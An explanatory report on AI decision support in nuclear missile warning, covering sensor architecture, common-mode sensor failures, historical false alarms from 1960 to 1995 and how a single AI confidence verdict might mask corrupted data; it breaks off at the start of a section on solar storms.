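# AI decision support in strategic warning when its sensors fail together

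## What is strategic warning, and what does AI do in it?

Strategic warning means detecting and assessing a possible nuclear missile attack in time for a country's leaders to act. The United States and Russia have run warning systems since the Cold War, and China now operates early-warning radars and infrared satellites too. Such a system combines satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, radars that follow objects in flight, computers that turn raw signals into tracks, and officers who judge whether the tracks amount to an attack. A country could lose its leadership and much of its nuclear force if the system misses a real attack, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

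Artificial intelligence serves here as decision support, meaning software that analyses data and advises the person who makes the decision. Some automation of this kind is decades old. The newer prospect is machine-learning models that sort the tracks, combine the sensor data and attach a confidence level to the result. Whether these models help depends a good deal on how they behave when their inputs become unreliable at the same time.

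US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, reserves "strategic warning" for notice, usually from intelligence, that hostilities may be imminent. Its sensor network is called Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) uses "strategic warning" for the whole process of detecting and assessing a nuclear attack. That meaning is more useful here because AI decision-support software is part of that process.

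Much of the American system is secret. The best public guide to its procedures is probably a partly redacted, 111-page STRATCOM instruction from 2011, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* and cautions that newer rules and equipment may have replaced parts of it. Saltini and colleagues say that they inferred parts of their account.

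### From a rocket plume to a president

A missile is easiest to detect while its engines burn, which lasts several minutes for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Infrared satellites detect the plume, but they also pick up aurora, solar glare and, as Hayes notes, jet afterburners. STRATCOM divides the work that follows into detection (telling a launch from these other sources), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests) and notification (passing the result to command centres). Operators can reduce spurious reports by accepting lower sensitivity, but STRATCOM concedes that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

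Once a missile's engines cut out, infrared satellites have much less heat to detect, and radar takes over the tracking. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's position and speed, whether or not the object is hot. The early-warning radars in the 2011 instruction are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Combat Forces Command, the part of the US Space Force that operates missile-warning sensors, has since accepted a newer one in Alaska, the Long Range Discrimination Radar. A radar can't detect a missile until the missile rises above the radar's horizon, which happens later if the missile flies on a low, flattened path.

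Ground stations process both streams. Software computes each object's trajectory, likely impact point and time to impact, and compares the track with intelligence databases. Saltini and colleagues write that the system automatically generates an alert when the data cross preset thresholds, but that in the United States two independent sensor systems must first have detected the threat. This two-sensor requirement probably applies only to formal alerts, since officers have long been able to start conferring on the basis of satellite data alone.

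The most important officers at this point are those at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. In the older procedure described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director immediately contacts the sensor sites to check whether the report is valid, while the Pentagon's command centre opens a Missile Display Conference with the other command posts. If the sites confirm the report, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, and a missile attack conference adds the President. (The names have since changed, and the 2011 instruction lists National Event and National Threat conferences.) NORAD's commander assigns "high" or "low" confidence to the assessment, and high confidence has traditionally meant that more than one type of sensor supports it. Most events end at an early stage. Routine display conferences more than doubled between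 the late 1970s and the early 1980s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold, but by Hayes's account only six of these events led to a threat assessment conference.

If an event gets through all that, an emergency conference links the President with the defence secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other advisers, and the head of STRATCOM explains the options for retaliation. Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, describes this stage in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Staff have to connect the President to the command system, verify his identity and brief him on the adversary's intent, which may be unclear. They also have to explain the options and what each would do to civilians, neighbouring countries and allies. Meanwhile, the President has to consider whether the warning comes from a system fault, a procedural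 mistake or a cyber attack. He can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and missiles can't be recalled once launched.

The time for this is short. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) fired from closer in. The time can be broken down by stage using unclassified estimates from the mid-1980s, which assume 30 minutes for an ICBM and 12 for an SLBM.

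| Stage | Minutes after launch | Minutes left before impact, ICBM | Minutes left before impact, SLBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First infrared detection | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Computer evaluation | 2.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Radar confirmation | 5.5 to 9.5 | 20.5 to 24.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| NORAD's assessment | 6 to 10 | 20 to 24 | 2 to 6 |
| Time to decide, if launching a response takes 3 minutes | | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |
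| Time to decide, if launching a response takes 6 minutes | | 14 to 18 | 0 |

The SLBM column is the alarming one. In the slow case, radar confirmation arrives two and a half minutes before impact, too late to launch anything in reply, so waiting for the second sensor can use up all the time available for a decision.

More recent estimates differ from these and from each other mostly because they count different things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gets 18 to 28 minutes by subtracting only the launch process (two minutes for ICBMs, twelve for submarines) from the flight time, so its figure covers both warning and decision. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimate that the President himself would have less than 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, also subtracts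 the time needed to establish that the attack is real, which leaves two or three minutes at best. The 1980s figures for ICBMs are generous because they leave out the time it takes to find the President, assemble the conference and brief everyone on it.

### Why the system waits for a second kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensor types using different physics, usually infrared and radar, should confirm an attack. "Phenomenology" here means the physical effect that a sensor measures. The rule is useful because the ordinary causes of error differ between the two types. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it doesn't show up on radar as an object climbing through space. A fault in a radar receiver doesn't produce heat that an infrared detector could pick up. The rule's value depends on the two types' errors being independent.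 If they were, and each type raised a false alarm on one occasion in a thousand, both would raise one together on one occasion in a million.

Under the rule, infrared and radar together can confirm that a missile is flying, but not what it carries. As War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out, a strike becomes unambiguously nuclear only at the end of the missile's track. Separate satellite sensors can detect a nuclear detonation, but by then the warning has already had any effect it will have.

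STRATCOM continually measures whether the rule can work. Under the 2011 instruction, managers rate infrared and radar coverage of a defined threat area red (less than 25 per cent covered), yellow (25 to 74.9 per cent) or green (75 per cent or more), and the two ratings together indicate whether dual confirmation is available. The ratings are a crude estimate of sensor health, meaning whether a sensor can currently detect what it is there to detect. They capture outages well, but a sensor that is running normally and giving wrong readings would presumably still count as green.

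For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders do not wait for confirmation. They have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which means reporting as fast as possible and accepting more false reports. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to release a warning message, but in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one. Hayes observes that this theatre system shares satellites and some ground stations with the supposedly near-faultless strategic system, so bad data or a misconfiguration could affect both.

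### How both sensors can fail at once

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail at the same time. In missile warning it can take at least four forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A single event can blind several sensors at once. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, gives the example of a high-altitude nuclear explosion that releases X-rays and gamma rays into the atmosphere. The X-rays ionise a layer of air 60 to 80 kilometres up, which absorbs radar signals and stops early-warning radars from seeing through it. A strong solar storm can do comparable damage to both radars and satellites. Losing sensors is dangerous partly because the cause is ambiguous, since an attacker would also want to blind them.

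Sensors can also mislead together when they are all working perfectly. A rocket carrying a scientific payload has a hot plume and returns a solid radar echo, so infrared and radar will both correctly detect a large rocket taking off. The error is in inferring an attack from that launch, and adding a third sensor of the same general kind would only make everyone more confident. The remedy is information from outside the sensors, such as notice of the launch. STRATCOM's instruction categorizes domestic and cooperative launches by whether its sensors are likely to detect them.

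A shared computer or data link can corrupt good data after the sensors have collected it. In 1979 a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike got into a warning computer. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) recounts that officers recognised the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data and found no launches. This check works only while someone can still reach the raw data. Failures at shared facilities can also cut off data. Two burst water pipes at STRATCOM's headquarters caused significant outages in the winter of 2010–11. Backups exist for such losses. Infrared satellite data can flow through more than one ground site, and sensor crews read out events by voice in a set format if data lines or the central computers go down. But nobody has a reason to switch to a backup when a computer is still running and its errors have not been noticed.

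In the remaining form, which is the newest and least documented, AI models share the same error. If one model interprets infrared data and another interprets radar data, but both learned from records of the same past launches, both could misread an unfamiliar missile or familiar noise in an unfamiliar pattern. No public account describes this happening in a missile-warning system. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), from an advocacy group, offers the closest thing to an official remedy by suggesting the use of several algorithms trained on different datasets. This would help if one dataset were bad, but it would help less if all the datasets lacked the same thing, and none would include a real nuclear attack.

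Combining data from different sensors in a single model raises a related problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensor types, together with optimism about AI's ability to tell real alarms from false ones, undermines dual phenomenology. The same reasoning applies to any country. If the software uses infrared data to interpret a faint radar return, the radar is no longer an independent check. Such a model might well be more accurate than two separate ones on an ordinary day, but the officer reading its output would have no way to notice when it was wrong.

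### What is in service, and what is still a plan

The United States is now replacing much of this machinery. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in American nuclear command, control and communications, many of them due for replacement. The public record does not support treating every upgrade as an AI upgrade.

The systems in service use fairly traditional automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated: they detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that characterise threats from raw sensor feeds, and command-centre software that presents leaders with options and their consequences. None of these functions requires machine learning. In September 2025 the Space Force's Space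 Operations Command accepted a new ground system for processing infrared satellite data, part of the FORGE programme, and advertised gains in speed, accuracy and resistance to cyber attack.

*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Defense Support Program (DSP), whose first satellite was launched in 1970, ended in September 2026 when the Space Force moved the last two satellites into a graveyard orbit. Its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit and further sensors in highly elliptical orbits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a low-orbit layer as still in development. Until newer satellites arrive, the infrared half of dual phenomenology therefore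 depends more heavily on one family of satellites. It is hard to judge from outside how much this matters, because DSP data already passed through the same ground stations as SBIRS data.

The best-documented machine-learning project tries to reduce false tracks. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and face some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The two figures probably count different things, because together they imply about five real launches a month, whereas Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift. The project's software scores each track on dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding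 any real events.

That result is useful but limited. An 80 per cent cut would still leave 240 false tracks for each real one. If the study had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, it contained only about 80 real ones, and a system that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of three or four per cent. The Space Force's announcement gives no breakdown, so the study may have included far more real tracks.

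It is also unclear whether operators would see the tracks that the software doubts. The Space Force described the aim as reducing the false events presented to operators, which suggests that the software would remove some tracks. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company building the software, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that it would flag a doubtful track and still present it to a person to decide. If the software wrongly flags a real missile track, the operator can overrule it, but not if the software has deleted the track. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported a plan to integrate the software into the SBIRS ground stations and start using it in 2025. No public confirmation has followed, and Agahi, writing in November 2026, still refers to it as a project under development in 2024.

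The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is further from service. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, put the plan out to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The system would combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture, and would display new data within five seconds of arrival, preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst, a supervisor or an automated process. DIU also asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which an officer would need to check whether two sensors really agree. But it also wants "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects "in degraded data environments". Degraded data will sometimes support high confidence, but this requirement will put pressure on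 developers to build a system that reports it even when the data don't.

This is a request for prototypes, and the resulting tools may never become part of the nuclear warning chain. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it mainly as a tool for missile defence, where operators have to ration scarce interceptors. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command and control. They cite STRATCOM's statement that AI will be central to modernisation, along with work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agencies. The STRATCOM statement is decent evidence of intent, but the laboratory partnerships concern research and model evaluation, so they are weak evidence about what runs on a warning console.

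### What AI could add

Advocates claim that AI's main benefit is time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that a model able to find patterns faster than a human analyst could give leaders longer to decide and de-escalate. On the figures above, the gain would be real but limited, because computer evaluation already takes only about half a minute and no software can make a missile rise over a radar's horizon sooner. Any time saved would have to come from the human work of sorting out conflicting reports and briefing people. Higgins worries that states would use that time to respond faster.

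The other hope is that AI will make warning more accurate. A model could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or weigh it against intelligence and data from other sensors. But Messmer points out that very little data from nuclear crises exists, so a model trained on other data may misread such a crisis.

The proposed use of AI most relevant to sensors failing together is monitoring the sensors themselves. Agahi describes software that would examine readings for unusual patterns and tell operators when a warning comes from faulty equipment rather than an attack. There is no public sign that such software has been fielded for missile warning. It seems most promising when a single sensor drifts away from its neighbours, because their readings show what is normal. When one cause shifts all the sensors at once, comparing them reveals nothing unusual,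 and the software would need an independent source, such as a measurement of solar activity or a test signal with a known answer, to detect the problem.

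## What went wrong in past false alarms?

Public information shows how five false alarms started. In 1960 and 1983, one kind of sensor erred. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked but a shared computer system did not. In 1995, radars correctly detected a harmless rocket. The five cases therefore include only two of the four forms of common-mode failure. No single event blinded several sensors in any of these cases, though the solar storm of May 1967 came close when it jammed American warning radars. Nobody was yet using machine-learning models that could share an error.

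The evidence is much better for the American cases of 1979 and 1980. Officials wrote memos about them within days, and the government has since declassified many of these. Most of what is known about the Soviet and Russian cases comes from the people involved.

### When one kind of sensor was wrong

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of American radars facing the Soviet Union, began operating at Thule, Greenland, in October 1960. That same month, the Thule radar falsely reported a missile attack. It had picked up "echoes from the moon", according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary.

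The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a radar echo from it takes roughly two and a half seconds to return. If the radar sends out more pulses before then, it can match the echo to the wrong pulse. An echo that arrives 0.02 seconds after the latest pulse looks like an object 3,000 kilometres away, about where a missile might be.

The United States had no infrared warning satellites in service, so officers had no other direct way to check the radar report. According to a much-repeated account, they were reassured because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. They soon recognised that the report was false, and there is no public evidence that nuclear forces took any drastic action.

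A similar false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when a newly installed satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket plume would stand out against dark space. That night the Sun, a satellite and some high clouds lined up, and sunlight reflected from the clouds registered as burning engines.

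Soviet ground radars detected nothing, but this meant little for the first several minutes because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, doubted the warning for a different reason: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles" (Kimball, 2019, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*). He judged the warning false. No well-supported account describes Soviet nuclear forces preparing to launch, and the alarm ended when no missiles appeared.

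Petrov's importance is less certain. In Kimball's version, he broke protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, while in other versions he telephoned his superiors and told them the system had malfunctioned. Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, confirmed in the 1990s that the false alarm took place. But the account of Petrov's reasoning, which researchers have since tried to recreate in experiments, comes from his own later interviews. Russia's mission to the United Nations objected in 2006 that no decision to launch could have rested on a single system's data. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, although the American system had a similar rule.

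Neither alarm was a common-mode failure, and a working second sensor would have exposed both. In 1983, however, the second sensor could not yet detect anything. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that a computer mistake in an American radar system called PARCS had caused a seven-minute emergency conference in June 1978. PARCS is one of the last sensors that would detect an attack, and none of the earlier ones had detected anything, so a real attack was very unlikely from the beginning. When the warning comes from the first sensor in the sequence, there are no earlier readings to check it against.

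### Test data on live screens, November 1979

Four American command posts received missile warnings at the time: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and a backup for the Pentagon in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the product of a Senate investigation, explain how the data reached them. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data to all four posts directly. NORAD's computers also processed the data and sent out the results. So the other three posts had two versions to compare, one of which had not been through NORAD. (The older radars reported only to NORAD, so for their data there was no such check.)

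On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in a memo that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Odom (1979) forwarded the memo in *NORAD False Alarm*. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400, apparently counting missiles of all types.

The missiles on NORAD's screens came from a software test, which the U.S. Space Force describes as a planned simulation of a third world war that was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the simulated attack crossed from the test into the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that his people could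 not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

By Brown's account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, with the satellites detecting no launches and the radars no missiles. Similar doubts emerged after about a minute at NORAD, where staff had not immediately recognised the attack as fake because simulated attacks are designed to look real.

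NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Kimball writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had started up and no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same assurance. Brown's version is probably right, because he was writing secretly to the President and had less reason to distort the facts than he would have had in public.

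Brown wrote that the commands had rejected the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD recorded its confidence that there was no attack. The figures may well measure different steps, because officers could reject the data before NORAD formally did.

Brown also told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had "eliminated" the chance of a repeat, but test data passed as real twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch to the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors immediately, which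 was easier on 6 March because the organisers had told every user about the test three days ahead. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for an off-site test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The alarm also drew a protest from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. The Soviet ambassador delivered it on 13 November, and the secretary of state, Vance (1979), passed it to Carter. Brezhnev insisted on excluding such errors completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He had also read that nobody told the President or the defence secretary about the alarm, and he complained that the world could reach the brink without American leaders knowing it.

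Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed Brezhnev's message as the opening of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp answer. Washington eventually replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought that the Soviets had reason to worry and that the reply was insulting. He noted privately that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence". Brezhnev had good reason for concern, because Soviet sensors might detect American forces reacting to a false alarm. The National Security Archive recounts that when reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether this could start a chain reaction, an official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

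### Random 2s, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that six minutes in, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. It also reports that twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly all landed.

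Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts for transmission. NORAD constantly sent messages to check that the lines worked, and these had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, and differently for each command post. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed normal, and its staff had no way to see what they were sending out.

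Even here, the explanation is incomplete. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark.

According to Hart and Goldwater, three things revealed the error: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false.

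Their forces reacted anyway, and in less than two minutes SAC had sent its crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. The President's emergency command aircraft also taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent the Pentagon. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standard procedure for such a conference included getting the Pacific Command's flying command post ready to leave. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) notes that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of missiles during the same conference. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down a minute later.

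On 28 May, before the 3 June false alarm, SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and NORAD had begun a technical investigation. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to find the fault, and the false missiles came back. A program that NORAD had installed to catch the error failed to stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and this time SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

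NORAD then removed the space for the number of missiles from the test messages. It gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings and added software to check that each message went out unchanged. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, his new orders required him to first compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors. Some of the revised procedures are still secret. The government withheld the passage describing them when it released the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025.

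### Which night did Brzezinski get the call?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and make sure that SAC was getting its planes off the ground. Odom rang back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the President, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

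Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979. In March 2020, after the Archive had published more documents, Kimball revised his article to date the call to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June much better, since the November alarm is usually placed at 8:50 in the morning. The number 2,200 also looks like the result of a fault that turned zeros into 2s, though 250 does not. But Kimball still gives the cause as a simulated attack, which is what caused the November alarm. Most likely the call came in June 1980 and someone later confused the two events. In the Archive's newer release, Odom describes the June conference call as "eerie", which shows that he was on the line that night but doesn't establish what he told Brzezinski.

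### A real rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars tracked a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path that resembled the start of an American attack. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. A single missile can look like the start of a war because an attacker might use one to blind the radars before the main attack. The radars were working properly, but Norway's advance notice to Russia about the launch apparently never reached the radar crews.

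Most of the evidence against an attack was therefore outside the radar data, in the notice and the absence of any crisis that might lead to war. As the minutes passed, the rocket also headed away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, the "nuclear briefcase". The alarm ended when the rocket came down in the sea near Spitsbergen.

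People disagree about how close this alarm came to causing a launch. Yeltsin is the only leader known to have activated such a system because of a warning, so the alarm got further up the chain than any of the American ones did. But the main evidence is his own statement, and some Russian specialists doubt that he ever faced a serious decision. Activating the system would also only have opened a channel through which he could give an order. The warning seems to have reached the top, but the evidence doesn't show that a launch was likely.

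A similar American case is better documented. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Early in a flight, software can only estimate a range of possible impact points, which operators call a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and the emergency command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes later, more tracking data resolved the alarm by showing that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

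### How often officers had to confer

According to the Senate report, American officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, nearly twelve a day. Hart and Goldwater write that all of these followed a real physical signal or a change in the sensors' set-up. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference.

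| Date | What set off the conference | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar in Oregon tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit | Interpretation of a real object |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data reached the live displays | Shared computer |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarine missiles on a training launch | Interpretation of a real launch |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put 2s into messages | Shared communications equipment |

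GAO counts the alarm of 6 June as a fifth, probably mistakenly. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers kept the alarm below that level. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the President.

Half the serious alarms came from equipment behind the sensors. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of computers or communications equipment sending false data, and its spokesmen could only guess that this happened two or three times a year. Even a brief alarm could be frightening. On 3 October, the radar's report implied that a missile had been launched from just off the Oregon coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

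### Did "human safeguards" work?

Brown described the failures somewhat differently depending on his audience. On 7 June 1980, he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, a memo on how to answer outside questions, Brown (1980) wrote that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer data.

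Hart and Goldwater's Senate report said that "in no way" had the United States come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. GAO thought that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, its head, Bowsher (1985), told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments can all be true, since bombers might take off by mistake without anyone being near a decision to use them. But the Senate report does not mention the call to Brzezinski. If Gates's account is right, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from waking the President.

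Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, made the broadest criticism of Brown's optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will keep producing. He argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the real problem was the design of the command system, and that a false alarm might have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

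The events of 1980 support him fairly well. Test data was again mistaken for real data within four months of the fix that was supposed to prevent it. The Soviet training launches came little more than a week after this second mistake, so the coincidence he had in mind was plausible. His claim that officials were reluctant to learn is harder to accept in full, because the June alarms led to real changes in SAC's orders and NORAD's messages.

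Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, was more concerned about time. In the late 1970s American war plans added an option to launch while under attack, and Blair argued that this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. The June alarm illustrates his concern, because officers privately rejected it within two or three minutes but did not formally close the incident until 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than an ICBM's flight. Blair also wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, though without setting off alerts, and Bowsher testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

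Brown was right that people had caught the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, but the evidence doesn't support his claim that they would catch every one. They succeeded in those years because they could check the sensors directly. The June 1980 error was also obvious, because it reported that missiles had landed when none had. Hart and Goldwater asked, but could not answer, whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began just after a burst of stray data.

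### What a single verdict would have hidden

Suppose an AI system had combined all the sensor data in these cases and shown officers only its conclusion, such as "attack, high confidence". In 1960 this would have made little difference, because radar was the only kind of sensor available. If infrared satellites had also been available, a reasonable model would probably have given the radar echoes from the Moon a low score.

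The false alarm of November 1979 would have been much more dangerous with an AI model assessing the warning data, if the simulated attack had entered the model's inputs. The infrared and radar data would have agreed, because the people who write an exercise make them agree, and high confidence would have been the correct conclusion from those inputs. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the problem only because they had data that had bypassed NORAD's computers. They would not have had that data if their display had shown only the model's verdict.

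The quality of an AI system would hardly have mattered in June 1980, because NORAD's computers had correctly found no attack and a faulty chip changed the message afterwards. If an AI had sent only a short verdict, the corruption might have been harder to spot. An officer can tell that a report of 220 landed ICBMs is false, because someone would have noticed the impacts, but a confidence score that changed from 0.02 to 0.92 in transmission would look normal.

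In the 1983 case, the result would have depended on how the model treated the radars, which had detected nothing. If it had counted their silence as evidence against an attack from the first minute, it would have correctly rejected the alarm, but it would also have discounted real missiles still below the radars' horizon. If it had ignored the radars until missiles could have risen above the horizon, it would have had only the satellite's false report to go on. Petrov's argument about five missiles relied on his idea of how a war would start, and a model that scores only sensor tracks could not have made it. In 1995, the model would have been right to report a large rocket with high confidence. Whether it then classified the rocket as an attack would have depended mainly on whether anyone had given it Norway's notice of the launch.

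Software could have helped in some of these cases. A program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data could have caught the June 1980 error within seconds, before SAC's crews reached their aircraft. But the program would have needed to keep the two sources separate and show officers that they differed.

Disagreement between command posts was one of the three clues that exposed the false attack in June 1980. Bowsher complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other posts processed data differently, and so could reach different assessments from the same inputs. The Air Force had identified the problem in 1980 and had resolved only about half the differences. Giving every post the same AI model would remove these differences. That would help when the model is right, but when it is wrong, every post would show the same wrong answer and officers would have no disagreement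 to alert them.

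## How can a solar storm disable radars and satellites together?

A large solar eruption sends radio waves, fast particles and a cloud of magnetised gas towards Earth, and they arrive at very different times. The radio waves mostly disturb radars, the particles mostly disturb satellites, and the gas cloud degrades both. These differences make a single eruption less likely to knock out radar and infrared warning at the same moment. A run of eruptions over several days is more dangerous, because radio waves from a new one can arrive while particles or gas from an earlier one are still disrupting satellites.

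### What arrives, and when

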